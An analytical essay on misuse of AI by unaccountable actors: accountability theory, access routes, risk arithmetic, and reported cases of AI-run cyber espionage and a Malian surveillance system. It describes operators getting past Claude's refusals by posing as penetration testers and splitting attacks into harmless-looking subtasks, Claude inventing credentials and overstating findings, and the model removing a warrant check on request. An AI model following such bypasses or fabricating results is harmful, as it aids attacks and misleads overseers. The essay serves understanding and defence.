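# Misuse of advanced AI by unaccountable actors: access, accountability and damage to social order

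## Who the unaccountable actors are and how AI reaches them

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people, for example by breaking into their computers, spying on them or deceiving them. The users may be lone criminals, companies or governments. The same system usually has legitimate uses too, which is called dual use, so a developer who makes a model better at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Researchers worry largely because AI reduces the labour needed to do harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, write that one motivated person with AI help could do what used to take teams of experts.

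Most users of advanced AI can be held accountable by an employer who can dismiss them, a court that can fine them, or voters who can remove them from office. Some users are under no such authority, or none that can constrain them in practice. If they misuse a capable AI tool, the harm can reach beyond the immediate victims to social order, meaning the laws, institutions and habits of trust that let strangers live, trade and govern together.

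### What it means to answer for something

Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, narrows "accountability", which in political talk covers almost any good quality an institution might have, to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a defendant whom the court acquits has still answered for what he did.

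Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. A company that publishes figures on the abuse of its product informs the public, but it is accountable only if a particular forum can question the figures and act on them. Accountability also comes after the fact, while control is a broader notion that includes everything that steers conduct beforehand, such as orders, licences, financial incentives and laws. The difference matters for AI because many defences against misuse work beforehand, through access control, which is any measure that decides who may use a model, for what, and on what conditions. Blocking an account, for example, stops a person from using the model but does not make them explain their conduct to anyone.

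An unaccountable actor is a person, company or state body that can use AI to harm others without facing questions or consequences. A hacker may live beyond the reach of the victim's police. A fraudster may be anonymous, so the body that could question them does not know whom to summon. A security service may answer only to the minister who gave the order. Responsibility can also be hard to trace because many parties were involved, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When a ministry, a contractor and a software supplier each did a part, outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Bovens was writing about public officials, but an AI service involves at least as many parties, with its developer, cloud host, reseller and user.

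Identifying these actors does not require a view on what they believe. Conduct is easier to judge than values, because outsiders can establish coercion, fraud and evasion of the law from evidence, whatever the politics or religion of the person responsible. People disagree about what the values of well-functioning societies are, and governments that lock up their critics also claim to uphold them. Evasion of the law is the weakest of the three tests, since a state can legalize its own coercion and a dissident may have to break a bad law. When an act is legal but coercive, or illegal but not coercive, coercion should count for more than legality.

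### Sorting risks by whose act it was

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) similarly classifies AI risks by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. It uses a method borrowed from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes with yes-or-no tests until every one is covered.

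Their tree starts with harm to a whole society caused by AI technology. If nobody can identify a unified group as mainly accountable for creating the technology, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. If there was such a group, the type depends on what its members expected or intended. The harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected", if they foresaw no major effect on society, and Type 3, "worse than expected", if they foresaw a major effect but no substantial risk. It is Type 4, willful indifference, if they saw the danger and went ahead anyway for profit or influence. Intentional harm is Type 5, criminal weaponization, unless the creators were acting for a government, in which case it is Type 6, state weaponization.

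Misuse by unaccountable actors falls mainly under Types 5 and 6. It also includes the part of Type 4 in which a supplier sells a tool despite having good reason to suspect what the customer wants it for. Part of Type 1 also qualifies, where thousands of people each contribute a little and no one is accountable for the combined effect. Types 2 and 3 are mostly excluded because they concern honest misjudgement.

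Critch and Russell's decision tree fits many real cases imperfectly because it sorts by the intentions of the people who created the technology. In ordinary misuse, the creator is a company that wanted no harm, and the person with the bad intention is a customer. Anyone who applies the tree strictly to the developer will classify a criminal's phishing campaign as Type 2, 3 or 4, which is no help. Critch and Russell themselves depart from this criterion when they discuss criminals. Their example is a program for piloting delivery drones that somebody repurposes to carry explosives. For misuse, it is better to go through the tree twice, once for the developer and once for the user, and to expect different answers.

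AI that acts against its own operator is a different risk, which Grey and Segerie class as misalignment and keep apart from misuse.

### How the tools reach people

An actor who wants a capable model has roughly six ways to get one, and each has a control meant to close it.

| Route | What the actor does | Control meant to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Signs up and pays like anyone else | Safeguards: training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring, bans |
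| False identity | Signs up under another name or through a front company | Identity verification, of the kind banks carry out |
| Stolen credentials | Uses a real customer's login or access key | Login security, alarms on unusual use, fast cancellation of keys |
| Copied outputs | Trains a model of his own on another model's answers (distillation) | Limits on volume, detection of bulk querying, contract terms |
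| Downloaded weights | Runs a model whose trained parameters are public (an open-weight model) | The developer's decision, before release, whether to publish |
| A state's own purchase | Buys a finished system, or the chips and staff to build one | Export controls, the seller's checks on the buyer, procurement law, courts and parliaments |

The controls depend on one another. Banning an ordinary account does little if the person can return the next day under a new name. Someone with stolen credentials can get around an identity check, because the account belongs to a real, innocent customer who already passed it.

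An account, whether honest, false or stolen, leaves the model on machines that the provider controls, where staff can watch the traffic and cut it off. But someone who has downloaded the weights, or trained a passable copy, no longer needs the provider. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their research for the organisation GovAI, Anderljung and Hazell point out that nobody can undo the release of an open-source system, even if severe harm starts to appear, and that users can remove its safeguards or restore abilities that the developer took out. Critch and Russell looked for a technical way to stop users removing safeguards. A developer would join the tool to a small checking program that rejects forbidden requests, then scramble the combined code with a cryptographic method called indistinguishability obfuscation, so that nobody could remove the check. They conceded in 2023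 that the method was too inefficient to be practical.

A state buying AI for its own use differs from the other cases because the buyer is often the body that would enforce the rules against anyone else. Restraint has to come from the seller, from the buyer's own courts and parliament if they work, or from other governments. Anderljung and Hazell cite the controls on exporting AI hardware to China, which the US government introduced partly because of surveillance and military uses.

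### Structured access and the case for restriction

Under structured access, a developer keeps its model on machines it controls and lets people use it as a service, instead of handing over the model. The developer can monitor this service, withdraw it, and give users different levels of access. For example, it might let everyone ask ordinary questions, let a few known security firms probe software for flaws, and withdraw either permission when someone abuses it.

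To assess when such restrictions are worth their downsides, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages: a malicious person gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces consequences while the victims get some remedy. Others can intervene at each stage. With pornographic deepfakes, for instance, the developer can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery and decline to publish the model, a social media company can find the images and stop people from sharing them, and a court can punish whoever made them if the law forbids them.

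Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene late, because early restrictions also block legitimate uses. For example, a rule that stops a language model from producing any text about violence also stops people from using it to write or analyse violent fiction. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think restrictions on capabilities are most warranted when some or all of these conditions hold: the possible harm is especially large, measures at later stages are not enough alone, and the developer can target the restriction narrowly. To illustrate the possible scale of harm, they mention a drug-discovery model that researchers used to find over 40,000 potential toxins, some of which were predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

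The case for stopping unaccountable actors at the start of the chain is stronger because one of the later measures doesn't work on them. Punishment and redress, at the end of the chain, are accountability in Bovens's sense, and by definition they fail with someone whom no forum can reach. Deterrence fails too. But a developer seldom knows in advance who these actors are, so the restriction applies to everyone, including the large majority who could have been held to account.

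How much that matters depends on how narrow the restriction is. Anderljung and Hazell are hopeful, though not certain, that progress in structured access will ease the tradeoff. In their example, a developer monitors outputs, flags users who consistently produce inappropriate content and adjusts their access, which would barely affect other users if the classifier is reliable. But it may not be reliable, and a patient actor can spread requests over many accounts so that none stands out.

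### Why numbers matter

A provider that screens its users well may still have millions of them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why large numbers are a danger in themselves. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and the rest some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one, meaning that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

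Under that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

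He argues from an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Hardly anyone would want to. But for any act, however reckless or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it, and if enough people have the means, at least one of them would do it.

A short calculation puts figures on this. Let *p* be the chance that one user causes a disaster in a given year, and *n* the number of users. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one disaster that year is

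$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Take *p* as one in a million. With forty users the result is about 0.004%, or one year in 25,000. With a million users it is about 63%. (It falls short of 100% because in some years two or more people would act and in others nobody would.)

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula over many years to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once biotechnology is widespread. The median is about 0.7/(*np*) years. As a proxy for *n*, the number of people able to exploit some future dangerous genetic technique, the paper uses the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers indexed under "genetic techniques" in the medical database PubMed from 2008 to 2015. If *p* is one in a million for each person, the median survival time is 3.8 years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives this figure and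 also a median of 251 years if there are only 2,755 capable entities.

These figures are not forecasts. The one in a million is a round number that nobody measured, and for small *p* a tenfold error in it shifts the median tenfold. Publishing five papers also doesn't make someone able to build and release a pathogen, and Sotos himself says that *n* should include only people who have, or can acquire, every step from making the weapon to delivering it. Likewise, having an AI account doesn't make someone capable of causing a disaster. But AI may enlarge the group of people who are capable. How much more an actor can do with AI than without it is called uplift.

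The formula also holds only if users act independently, if they all have the same *p*, and if one act is enough.

The independence assumption fails because people copy each other and share tools. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack in his imaginary history would give many other people the idea. A newly published way around a model's safeguards raises *p* for every user on the same day, and a fix lowers it for all of them.

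The assumption that *p* is equal for all users is plainly false. Suppose that one of the million users is certain to act and the rest never would. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of disaster is now 100%. This also changes what a provider should do. If every user poses the same risk, halving the number of users only lowers the yearly chance from 63% to 39%, but if one person poses all of it, a check that finds him removes it entirely. Sotos says that any model with *p* spread around a mean will give a shorter survival time. This is true when *p* differs from person to person, but not when we are uncertain about a value of *p* that everyone shares. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless and *p* is zero for everyone, and a 10% chance that *p* is one in 100,000 for everyone. The average is again one in a million, but the chance of disaster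 is only about 10%.

The assumption that one act is enough to cause a disaster fits a pandemic but little else. If a disaster required five separate acts within a year, and each of a million users had a one-in-a-million chance of committing one that year, it would happen in roughly 0.4% of years. Bostrom allows for this. In his story, the danger is that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, not that a single bomb would end civilisation. Each act of fraud or spying does less harm still, and the harm adds up with no threshold at which it becomes a disaster.

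Bostrom suggests some modest remedies, such as having a small number of closely monitored companies sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. This applies structured access to biology. But he thinks general protection against technologies that let individuals kill on a vast scale would require ubiquitous, real-time surveillance worldwide. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power to coerce people, and it is hard to name a forum that could question them.

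### Harm that nobody notices

Much misuse of AI leaves no evidence as obvious as a destroyed city, and a forum cannot question anyone about an act it does not know of. Harm can go unnoticed in at least three ways. The actor may conceal it from the victims, as when a spy secretly reads a ministry's mail for a year. Actors may spread it over many small acts, none of them worth a complaint. Fifty thousand false comments in a public consultation might change a regulation, for example, though a single one would not. Or the damage may be to an institution that seems sound until it comes under strain, as when officials discover during a disputed election that too few people trust the count. This is a working distinction that is not established in the literature, and one operation can do harm in all three ways.

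Critch and Russell compare the small acts to lead in food, which slowly damages mental health even though nobody can perceive the amount in a single meal. Societies avoid this harm by having regulators test food rather than relying on diners to notice the lead.

The nearest concept in the study of crises is the creeping crisis. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, with precursor events that give warning, public and political attention that comes and goes, and an inadequate response from the authorities. One of their examples is organised crime in the Netherlands, where experts warned for years about drug gangs and the influence of criminal money on public institutions, but politicians did not make it a priority. On 18 September 2019, an assassin killed the lawyer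 Derk Wiersum outside his house in Amsterdam, and the next day politicians professed to be shocked.

Some of what Boin and colleagues observe applies to AI. Authorities who deal effectively with an early symptom may lose interest in the cause, which then has time to grow. A provider that bans a batch of accounts could easily do the same. Problems that nobody measures tend to go undetected, especially harm that consists of many small acts, which only a count will reveal. When the crisis breaks, officials find it hard to argue that they could not have seen it coming, and the public loses faith in them and in the institutions that should have acted.

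The concept fits concealed harm less well. Boin and colleagues apply it to COVID-19, climate change and antibiotic resistance, which developed where anyone could see them but received too little attention. A spy who covers his tracks is hard to detect, and public concern won't solve that problem unless someone can find the traces. AI misuse can also go undetected, and the cases on record are the ones somebody noticed, so they probably over-represent careless actors and the providers that look for misuse.

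## AI-run cyber espionage and its spread to individual criminals

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, detected a spying operation run through Claude accounts. It named the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

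The group's methods matter more than that yield. It used Claude Code, a version of the model that acts as an AI agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Claude did most of the hacking, whereas people had directed it throughout in an earlier case from June 2025.

### Who did what

A person picked each target and started the campaign. Claude then explored the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, and reported its findings. The operators had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Claude worked largely alone between those decisions. It sorted the stolen material by intelligence value and kept notes that allowed another team to take over.

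Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the working time in these examples was therefore between 1 and 14 per cent. The estimate for the whole campaign is higher, presumably because it includes the work of setting the campaign up.

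Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made data up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, which hid the overall plan from the model. The volume and persistence of the group's activity eventually exposed it. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

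### Doubts about the account

When the report appeared, some security researchers outside Anthropic complained that it gave them nothing to check and suspected that it exaggerated how much the AI had done alone.

The complaint about evidence is fair. Security companies usually publish technical indicators with such reports, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other defenders can search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. It also named no victims and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state, beyond calling the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since victims often want to stay anonymous and a group that relies on common open-source tools, as this one did, leaves fewer distinctive traces. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten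 months later, did include indicators for several groups. It also described GTG-1002 as a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, a weaker claim than the original one.

How autonomous the operation was depends on what one counts. Anthropic inferred its percentage from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, and it did not publish a method that others could apply. Counting single commands will nearly always give the machine the larger share, even if the machine is a simple scanning program that nobody would call autonomous. People made nearly all of the important decisions, however. Claude's errors also support the sceptics, because an operator who has to verify every claimed success does more work than the few minutes of approval in Anthropic's examples.

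Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. A report of its product hacking governments is embarrassing, but it also advertises the product's abilities. The company ended its report by arguing that these same abilities make Claude crucial for defence.

The best support for its description came a year later from Amazon. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) recounts an investigation by the company's threat analysts into attacks on universities in East Asia that began on 8 September 2026. The attacker, whom Amazon links to China, gave a set of AI agents a list of targets and a one-line goal. The agents failed for most of a day. Then, without anyone suggesting what to try next, they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. The attacker intervened in one session, to direct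 them to machines at a second university. The attacker had left the control server open to the internet, which let Amazon read the instructions and the AI's output. Amazon's evidence therefore does not depend on an AI developer's interpretation of its own logs.

This makes it hard to keep arguing that attackers cannot get this degree of independence from AI agents. It can't confirm that GTG-1002 worked as Anthropic said, because that operation used an older model and different software.

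### From a state-sponsored group to criminals

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated": state services, criminals seeking money and people with a political cause. GTG-1002 had to build the software that connected Claude to its hacking tools, but later attackers can download something similar because developers of security-testing programs now give away frameworks for managing teams of AI agents.

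One of the state services was GTG-20006, which Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage and with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group tied to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, which it then spent several days taking apart.

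The group used AI at every stage of the operation, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also watched for signs that security products had recognised the group's malware, and rewrote the malware when it was detected. People chose the targets and otherwise intervened mainly to improve the automated routines. Besides military secrets, the group stole civilian data, including more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from one North African government authority.

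GTG-20006 copied the private messages of Ukrainian and Russian speakers and made sure that the accounts' owners would see nothing unusual. Some owners may learn of the copying only because Anthropic found the operation and told someone about it.

Anthropic found several loosely connected operators who it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the owner pays. One of them broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and used that access to take data from about 200 of its client organisations. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Operators also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. In another case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the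 victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

These criminals knew much less about their victims than a spy would. They typically gave the AI a general aim and left it to work out how an unfamiliar company had arranged its systems and where the valuable data was. That work used to take time and skill, which protected companies whose only defense was the obscurity of their systems.

In several break-ins they also stole access keys, the codes that a company's software uses to call an AI model and charge the use to the company's account. One of the attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which the group compromised. Anthropic reports this separately from the theft from the 200 clients. The requests made with the key carried the name of an innocent customer, who was also charged for them.

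One ShinyHunters attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had broken into and extorted. Companies offer these rewards to outsiders who report security flaws honestly.

Governments have remained targets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, an agency story from December 2026, reported separate recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

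### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how common this is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study for Anthropic, comes closer by examining 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques, so the sample is not random.

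Guru and colleagues then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. They added the points instead so that a user with working malware but no known victim would still stand out. This is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it means a high score does not show that anyone was harmed.

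The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but say better detection may explain part of the rise.

Better detection could explain much of the rise in the share of riskier accounts. The sample contained about one riskier account for every two others in the first half of the study, and about 1.3 for every one in the second, so the ratio grew about two and a half times. This could have happened without any change in users if Anthropic had become two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier users, relative to the rest. The second half began around September 2025, when Anthropic caught GTG-1002, and Anthropic responded by improving its detection of this sort of misuse.

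Guru and colleagues report that users also shifted from asking for help with phishing to asking for help working inside networks they had already entered. Better detection of serious intruders would produce that shift too. The direction of the change is believable because Amazon and Google, using other sources of evidence, also see attackers handing more of the work to AI. However, the study cannot establish how large the change is. Its sample was chosen for its detail, so it also cannot support their claim that the number of such actors is growing.

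The study is more informative about what misuse usually looks like, at least among people who were caught. It found that 560 accounts, about two-thirds of the total, used Claude to write malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network after a break-in. Most users were preparing attacks and used the AI as a programmer. GTG-1002 was far from typical. It got the maximum score of 100, even though it used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had the AI link the techniques into one continuous operation, which the catalogue has no entry for.

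### Google's findings in November 2026

Google can observe misuse of its own Gemini models, and it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims, whatever tools the attackers used. Google's view of the danger has changed quickly. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group, its team for tracking hackers, described malware that calls on a language model while it runs as "still nascent". By September 2026 the team had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

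Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, said in its subtitle that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the analysts had for the first time found attackers using language models to discover a weakness and exploit it with no human in the loop. When the makers of popular web software published a security fix, the attackers' system, called exploit_agent, worked out what the fix repaired, then wrote and launched an attack to reach websites before their owners installed the update. Data about its victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites, and comments in one of its files were in Russian.

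Like Amazon, Google learned this from a server that the operator had left exposed. One of the comments called the system a pilot, so it may have been a trial. But in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst on Google's team, calls it the first case they had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence up to unauthorised access.

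Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects AI agents to be carrying out sophisticated attacks from beginning to end without people within three to six months. Google does not claim to have seen such an attack yet. The agents that attackers use today mostly exploit simple, known weaknesses, and they are easy to spot because they act quickly at the expense of stealth.

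This sounds more cautious than Anthropic, which had already written in September about operations that ran autonomously for hours or days. Much of the difference comes from the word "autonomously", which Anthropic applies to operations in which people still choose the targets and review the results. Anthropic says explicitly that these people have kept the decisions that matter most to them. More importantly, the companies agree that attackers are using familiar methods much faster and on more victims at once, and that both governments' spies and ordinary criminals are doing it.

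The FBI issued a similar warning in November about ARTEX, a free framework of AI agents that attackers had used since at least August against banks, technology companies, government bodies and others. ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, according to the FBI statement in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

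AI systems still make mistakes, but some of those mistakes now create work for defenders. Help Net Security reports that after the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to check each one.

### What monitoring and bans can do

In nearly all of these cases the AI developer relied on the same control. Automated filters flag traffic on its service, investigators examine it, and the developer bans the accounts and shares what it has learned with victims, other companies and the authorities. This sometimes works before any harm occurs. Help Net Security reports that when a Chinese-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack framework, Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while it was still trying to build the framework. Even a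 late discovery helps victims of spying, since a warning from the AI company may be the first they hear of it.

Monitoring begins only once someone has access, and an agent that takes over a company's systems in three hours leaves investigators very little time. Closing the account afterwards does not recover the stolen data. For this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access by withholding the full hacking abilities of their strongest models from the general public.

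A ban limits users' access but does not hold them accountable, and they lose little more than a subscription. Real punishment has to come from someone else, such as police acting on the provider's intelligence, or a court if the provider sues, as Microsoft did over the hacking network Storm-2139.

Stolen keys weaken bans further. Anthropic reports that GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026, operated for a month using only other people's keys. Underground shops sell stolen model access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), and some victims have incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day, according to Help Net Security's report on Google's findings. Theft lowers the cost of good models, which Google had named as one of the main barriers for attackers.

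Nor could bans have stopped exploit_agent entirely, since it used local models, which run without a provider, alongside several commercial ones.

A case appears in an AI company's report only if the attacker used that company's product, the company noticed and gathered enough detail, and it then decided to publish. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. Readers who treat them as typical will overestimate the average criminal.

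Evidence from outside the AI companies corrects for this only in part. Amazon and Google each learned most from a server that had been left unsecured by mistake. So did other firms that studied Cairn, the framework used in the university attacks. One of them, NorForge, found more than 20 open control panels, Help Net Security reports. An attacker who runs a local model on a properly secured machine would escape both the AI companies' monitoring and searches for unsecured servers. The published cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but not of how many do it or how fast that number is growing.

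The companies are also reporting on their own performance. Anthropic has been more open about misuse than it had to be, but nobody outside the company can examine the accounts it failed to ban, question it about its figures, or ask why a stolen key was used for three weeks before someone stopped it.

### Guessing who is behind an attack

Investigators have often treated the quality of a cyberattack as a clue to who carried it out. A campaign against dozens of organisations, with custom tools and a system for processing stolen data, required a team of specialists, and few employers other than governments would pay for one. Anthropic now considers this clue unreliable because AI supplies the labour that used to distinguish well-funded groups from others.

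| Group | Who Anthropic thinks it is | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 | At least three organisations compromised |
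| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Access to at least 14 organisations |

The lone activist got into more organisations than GTG-1002 is known to have breached. But a political party's website is usually easier to enter than a defence ministry, so this doesn't make him the equal of a spy agency. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that governments' hackers still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against particular targets. Anthropic overstates the case when it writes that states and criminals now differ mainly in their intentions. Still, an investigator who knew only the scale of an attack could easily mistake one for the other.

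Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a study of banned accounts, supports a narrower version of the point. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

GTG-10007 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a group is working for a state. The group scouted foreign governments' networks, searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and collected military documents of the kind a state would want. Two of its members were students at a university in Hunan, and one was applying for jobs at a Chinese security company. It concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence service. The members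 could have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it or building a portfolio. A government that wanted to protest would first have to decide whether a state was responsible.

Such uncertainty makes accountability harder. A state can more plausibly blame criminals for its own spying when criminals could have done it. A government could also mistake the work of a few students for another state's attack and retaliate, which may be more dangerous. If investigators cannot tell whether a state or criminals carried out an attack, probably nobody will be held responsible.

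Other clues to an attacker's identity remain, including what the attacker wants. An extortionist must eventually ask for money, and few people besides a government at war need the design of a Ukrainian drone. Attackers who use a commercial model also leave a new kind of evidence, because the provider has a record of what they asked the model to do. That is probably how Anthropic could tell so much about two students in Hunan. The provider has no such record when the attacker runs a model locally, and the record points to the wrong person when the attacker uses a stolen API key. Because the record belongs to the provider, other governments and the accused had only Anthropic's word for it when the company attributed GTG-1002 to the Chinese state.

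## A national phone-surveillance system built by one consultant in Mali

Unlike victims of foreign spying, people whose own government spies on them cannot turn to it for help. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used the model to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). The system, Lakana 360, covers all three of the country's mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic describes Claude as the project's main engineering workforce.

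A military junta governs Mali. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that its security services detain and abduct opposition figures, journalists and members of civil-society groups. It therefore matters who can look up a phone number there and whose permission they need.

### What the system does with the data

The bottom layer of Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other parts of the software recognise speakers by voice, so they can follow someone who has switched to a new SIM card. They also match people against the national biometric civil registry and other state registries, which connects a phone to a legal identity. The system infers when people may be meeting in secret, keeps watch lists tied to areas on a map, and flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN, a service that hides a person's internet traffic from their phone company.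 One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

Some of these functions work against precautions that a worried person might take. Voice recognition can identify callers even after they change SIM cards, and using an encrypted messaging app may keep their messages private but make them look as if they have something to hide.

Claude seems to have built the dossier component without writing the dossiers that ANSE reads. Anthropic says the consultant used Claude for software design and engineering, and the finished platform ran entirely on the agency's premises with local models.

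It is less clear how well the platform works. Anthropic writes that the platform monitors 25 million SIM cards, while Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, says only that it can. Anthropic gives no figures for searches, dossiers or arrests. It could see what the consultant did with Claude, but probably not what happened on ANSE's machines.

The system's errors could do as much harm as its correct results. If it wrongly flagged one SIM card in a thousand, it would put 25,000 under suspicion. Software that infers secret meetings from phone data could easily mistake a crowd at a market or bus station for one. Language models also make things up. The GTG-1002 hackers could catch this quickly, because an invented password doesn't work. An officer who reads an invented association in a dossier has no such test, and may discover the mistake only after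 an arrest, if at all.

### The missing warrant

Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* interprets this as barring phone companies from handing over those records without an order. The judge, who can refuse to grant the order, is a forum in Bovens's sense.

Lakana 360's dossier component evidently once had a warrant requirement, because Anthropic reports that it was removed "at the operator's request". "Operator" probably means the person using Claude, as it usually does in Anthropic's report, although the same passage also uses the word for the phone companies. The component became part of a "national pipeline", with the warrant check off by default and no limit on how long the system keeps the data. Anthropic doesn't explain "national pipeline", but presumably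 the software now produces dossiers routinely as part of a nationwide system, rather than through individual searches that each need authorisation.

The law still requires an officer to get a judge's order, but the software does not check for one. Before the system existed, an officer who wanted to evade this rule would have had to do something conspicuous, such as forging an order or pressuring a phone company employee, but now he can evade it through ordinary use of the system.

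The change also makes it harder to review searches afterwards. A warrant application records who wanted the data and why, and an inspector or a defence lawyer can later demand to see it. Without an application, the only record of the search is whatever the system logs, and ANSE controls the logs. Because the agency keeps the data indefinitely, it can also search the past of someone who becomes a critic years from now.

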